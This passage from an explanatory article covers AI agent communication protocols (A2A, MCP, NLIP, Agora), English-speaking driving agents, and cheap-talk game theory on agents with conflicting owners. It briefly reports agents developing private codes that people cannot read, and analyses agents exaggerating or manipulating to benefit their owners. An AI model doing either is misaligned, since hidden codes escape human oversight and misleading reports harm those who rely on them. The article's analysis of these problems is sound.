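A published protocol can also prevent the silent mismatches that may follow when one maker updates a learned system. An A2A agent must state which version it uses, and an incompatible request produces a specific error. MCP's maintainers promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature (Model Context Protocol's release candidate, 2026), though the July version itself included changes that broke older software.

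Even a short standard can be hard to write unambiguously. NLIP limits binary content to audio, images, sensor data and a general category, but gives a video format as a valid example. One clause marks control messages with the value "control" in a field named MessageType, while another refers to a "control field" set to true. Two careful teams could interpret both rules differently, so agents built separately still need to be tested together.

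### Agora: English first, then a written routine

These protocols leave open how two agents should express a request they make thousands of times a day. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, argue that no single format is best on all three counts that matter:

- **Versatility:** it can express many kinds of message.
- **Efficiency:** it takes little computation and little network capacity.
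- **Portability:** it takes little human work to support.

Britain's Open Banking standard is efficient and easy for developers to support, but covers only banking. The formal vocabularies of the Semantic Web, a project to make web data readable by machines, can describe almost anything, but programmers have to build support for each one. English is versatile and needs almost no programming, but running a language model for every message is expensive, and the wording can be ambiguous.

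In the Agora system, the format depends on how often agents need it. In one demonstration, an agent called Alice manages bookings for guided tours in London, and an agent called Bob represents a weather service. The two agents run on different companies' language models.

1. Alice asks in English for the forecast on a certain date. Bob's model looks it up and answers in English.
2. After more of these exchanges, running the models has become the main cost. Alice checks whether Bob already supports a suitable protocol and finds none.
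3. The two agents negotiate one in English and write it down in a protocol document. A request will contain a location and a date. A reply will contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres, and one of four words for the weather.
4. Each agent's model writes a small program, or routine, to handle its side.
5. Alice's later requests carry the document's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its text. Bob's software recognises the hash and runs the routine without using the language model.
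6. If a routine fails, or Alice needs something unusual, the agents go back to English.

An agent that doesn't recognise a hash can download the document, check that it matches the hash, and have its language model follow the instructions. It needs to write a routine only if such requests become common. Agents that have never interacted can therefore use a document that others negotiated. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that this works without a central authority.

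Negotiating the weather protocol and writing the routines cost 0.043 US dollars, while an exchange in English cost 0.020 dollars on average. If running the routines costs almost nothing, the protocol becomes cheaper than English by the third exchange, when English would have cost 0.060 dollars in total. After 1,000 exchanges, English would have cost 20 dollars.

In a larger demonstration, 85 assistants made 1,000 requests to 15 agents that offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. The requests cost $7.67 in total with Agora and $36.23 with English alone. The saving was smaller than in the weather example, presumably because many requests were too rare to justify a routine. If every request were new, Agora would save nothing. Marro and colleagues told the agents where to find one another. The figures reflect 2024 models and prices.

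Agora is cheaper because a simple program can read the structured version of Alice's question. The saving doesn't come from message length, since the structured version is only 10 characters shorter than the English one (48 versus 58).

Unlike the private codes of the GlossoGen agents, an Agora document is in plain text, so a person or another agent can look up what each field means. The hash proves that both sides have the same text, but not that they interpret it the same way. If the document had left out the unit of temperature, Bob's routine might send Celsius and Alice's might read the number as Fahrenheit, and both routines would run without an error.

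### Cars that coordinate in English

Traffic is a harder test because drivers have little time and some of them are people. *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (Cui, Tang et al., 2025) tests simulated vehicles on tasks that require exchanging English messages to avoid a collision or keep traffic moving. Language models write the messages and make the high-level driving decisions. In the paper's method, LLM+Debrief, the agents discuss how they did and use their conclusions to improve. These agents coordinated better than language models without such practice.

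English could let human drivers take part as well. But discussion between rounds also helped the GlossoGen agents develop private codes, so vehicles that practise this way need testing with people and with vehicles that practised separately.

Writing and reading sentences also takes time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres a second. If one car's model takes a second to write a warning and another's takes a second to process it, the second car travels about 28 metres before it can react. A published one-byte code for "braking hard" would avoid most of this delay. As in Agora, the cars would then use English for situations that no standard lists, such as a mattress sliding off a roof rack.

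### When owners want different things

Most of the agents described so far shared a reward because one designer gave it to them. Agents with separate owners may have reasons to mislead each other even when they understand each other perfectly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a sender can credibly tell a receiver when their interests differ and messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are not binding and sending them has no direct effect on payoffs.

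Suppose a courier company's robot tells a building's lift controller how urgent its delivery is. The true urgency, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the robot knows it. The controller belongs to the building's owner and sets a priority, a, which it wants to equal θ. The courier company would always like a little more, θ + b. Each side's loss is the square of its distance from what it wants:

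controller's loss = (a − θ)²

courier's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The robot can't simply report θ. If b is 0.05 and the controller believes the reports, the robot gains by adding 0.05 to θ. If the controller then subtracts 0.05, the robot gains by adding 0.10, and so on.

Vaguer messages can still work. Suppose each message covers a range of urgencies and the controller responds with the middle of that range. Take two neighbouring ranges, with lengths ℓ and ℓ′, that meet at urgency t. The two messages lead to priorities t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. A robot exactly on the boundary must find them equally good, or it would be worth moving the boundary. Its preferred priority, t + b, therefore has to be halfway between them:

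t + b = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4

This gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b, so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the shortest has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to

Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The shortest range must have a positive length, so N distinct messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

For b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. They work like this:

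| Message | True urgency | Priority the controller gives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A robot with an urgency of 0.30 has an ideal priority of 0.35. Claiming "medium" gets it 0.30, while claiming "high" would get it 0.73, which is much further from its ideal, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

The number of usable messages falls quickly as interests diverge. Ten messages are possible only if b is below about 0.006. At b = 0.25, two messages would make the left-hand side exactly 1, but it must be below 1, so only one message is left and it conveys nothing. A larger vocabulary doesn't change these limits, so the controller would learn no more if the robot wrote a page of fluent English.

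With b = 0.05 and three messages, the controller's average loss is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it ignored the robot. The courier's average loss is 0.018. If the robot could bind itself to report the exact truth, the controller's loss would be zero and the courier's only 0.0025. Both owners would gain from a way to enforce honesty, such as spot checks with fines. Current protocols provide part of what enforcement needs. A2A's signed agent cards, for example, let others verify an agent's identity, so they know whom to hold responsible, but the signature doesn't show that the agent's reports are true.

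Crawford and Sobel's result describes a single exchange between players who reason perfectly. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) tested whether agents that learn by trial and error behave similarly. The sender and receiver had separate targets on a circle, and their interests were more alike when the targets were closer together. Earlier attempts to get competing agents to communicate with standard learning methods had failed. These agents learned to communicate when their interests partly conflicted, and they communicated more when they had more in common.

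The researchers also returned to a negotiation game in which self-interested agents had not learned to communicate. They found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it, and that a small change to the game was enough to make it emerge. When agents do not learn to communicate, the cause may be their incentives rather than the learning method.

Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication from manipulation, in which a sender influences the receiver to benefit itself at the receiver's expense. Measuring causal influence can't separate the two, because a successful lie also changes what the receiver does. A test of agents with different owners should therefore also check whether each side does better with the messages than without them.

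### Do agents still need to invent codes?

Language models have weakened the case for codes learned from scratch. Chen and colleagues point out that agents with language models can adapt to new tasks and teammates with little extra training. Agora weakens the case further, because when English is too expensive, agents can agree on a compact format and write it down. A learned code therefore has to be better than a well-designed written format, and Boldt and Mortensen found that this kind of comparison was missing.

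The usual argument for learned codes is that some machines lack the bandwidth or energy to use language. A small underwater robot's link might carry only 100 bits a second. At eight bits per character, Alice's weather question is 464 bits and would take 4.6 seconds to send. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 160 billion operations to write 20 tokens. A network with 100,000 parameters could produce a short coded message with about 200,000 operations.

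But these figures only show that such machines need short messages, and an engineer can also design those by hand. If both sides have the same list of 1,000 cities, 10 bits can identify the city and another 9 any day of the year. The weather question then takes 19 bits, or about a fifth of a second on the slow link. A learned sender may also use a few bits poorly, since Chauhan and Bera's hand-designed two-bit sender did far better than their learned one.

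A language model can also do the design work in advance, as with the *Overcooked* programs. It could write a compact communication code for small robots, and their makers could publish it. The robots wouldn't need to run a language model or learn a code from scratch.

Learned codes are more useful when nobody can list in advance what the messages should contain. A phone's measurement of a radio channel is hard to describe in words, and so is a full lidar scan of a busy road. A hand-written list leaves out whatever its designers didn't think to name. Vehicles with the same network detected objects more accurately when they shared learned features instead of such a list.

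Agents with different owners can still share a learned code through a common reference, like those that mobile-network companies are working on. An agent could announce which reference it supports through a protocol such as A2A, send sensor data in the learned format, and use English for anything unexpected.
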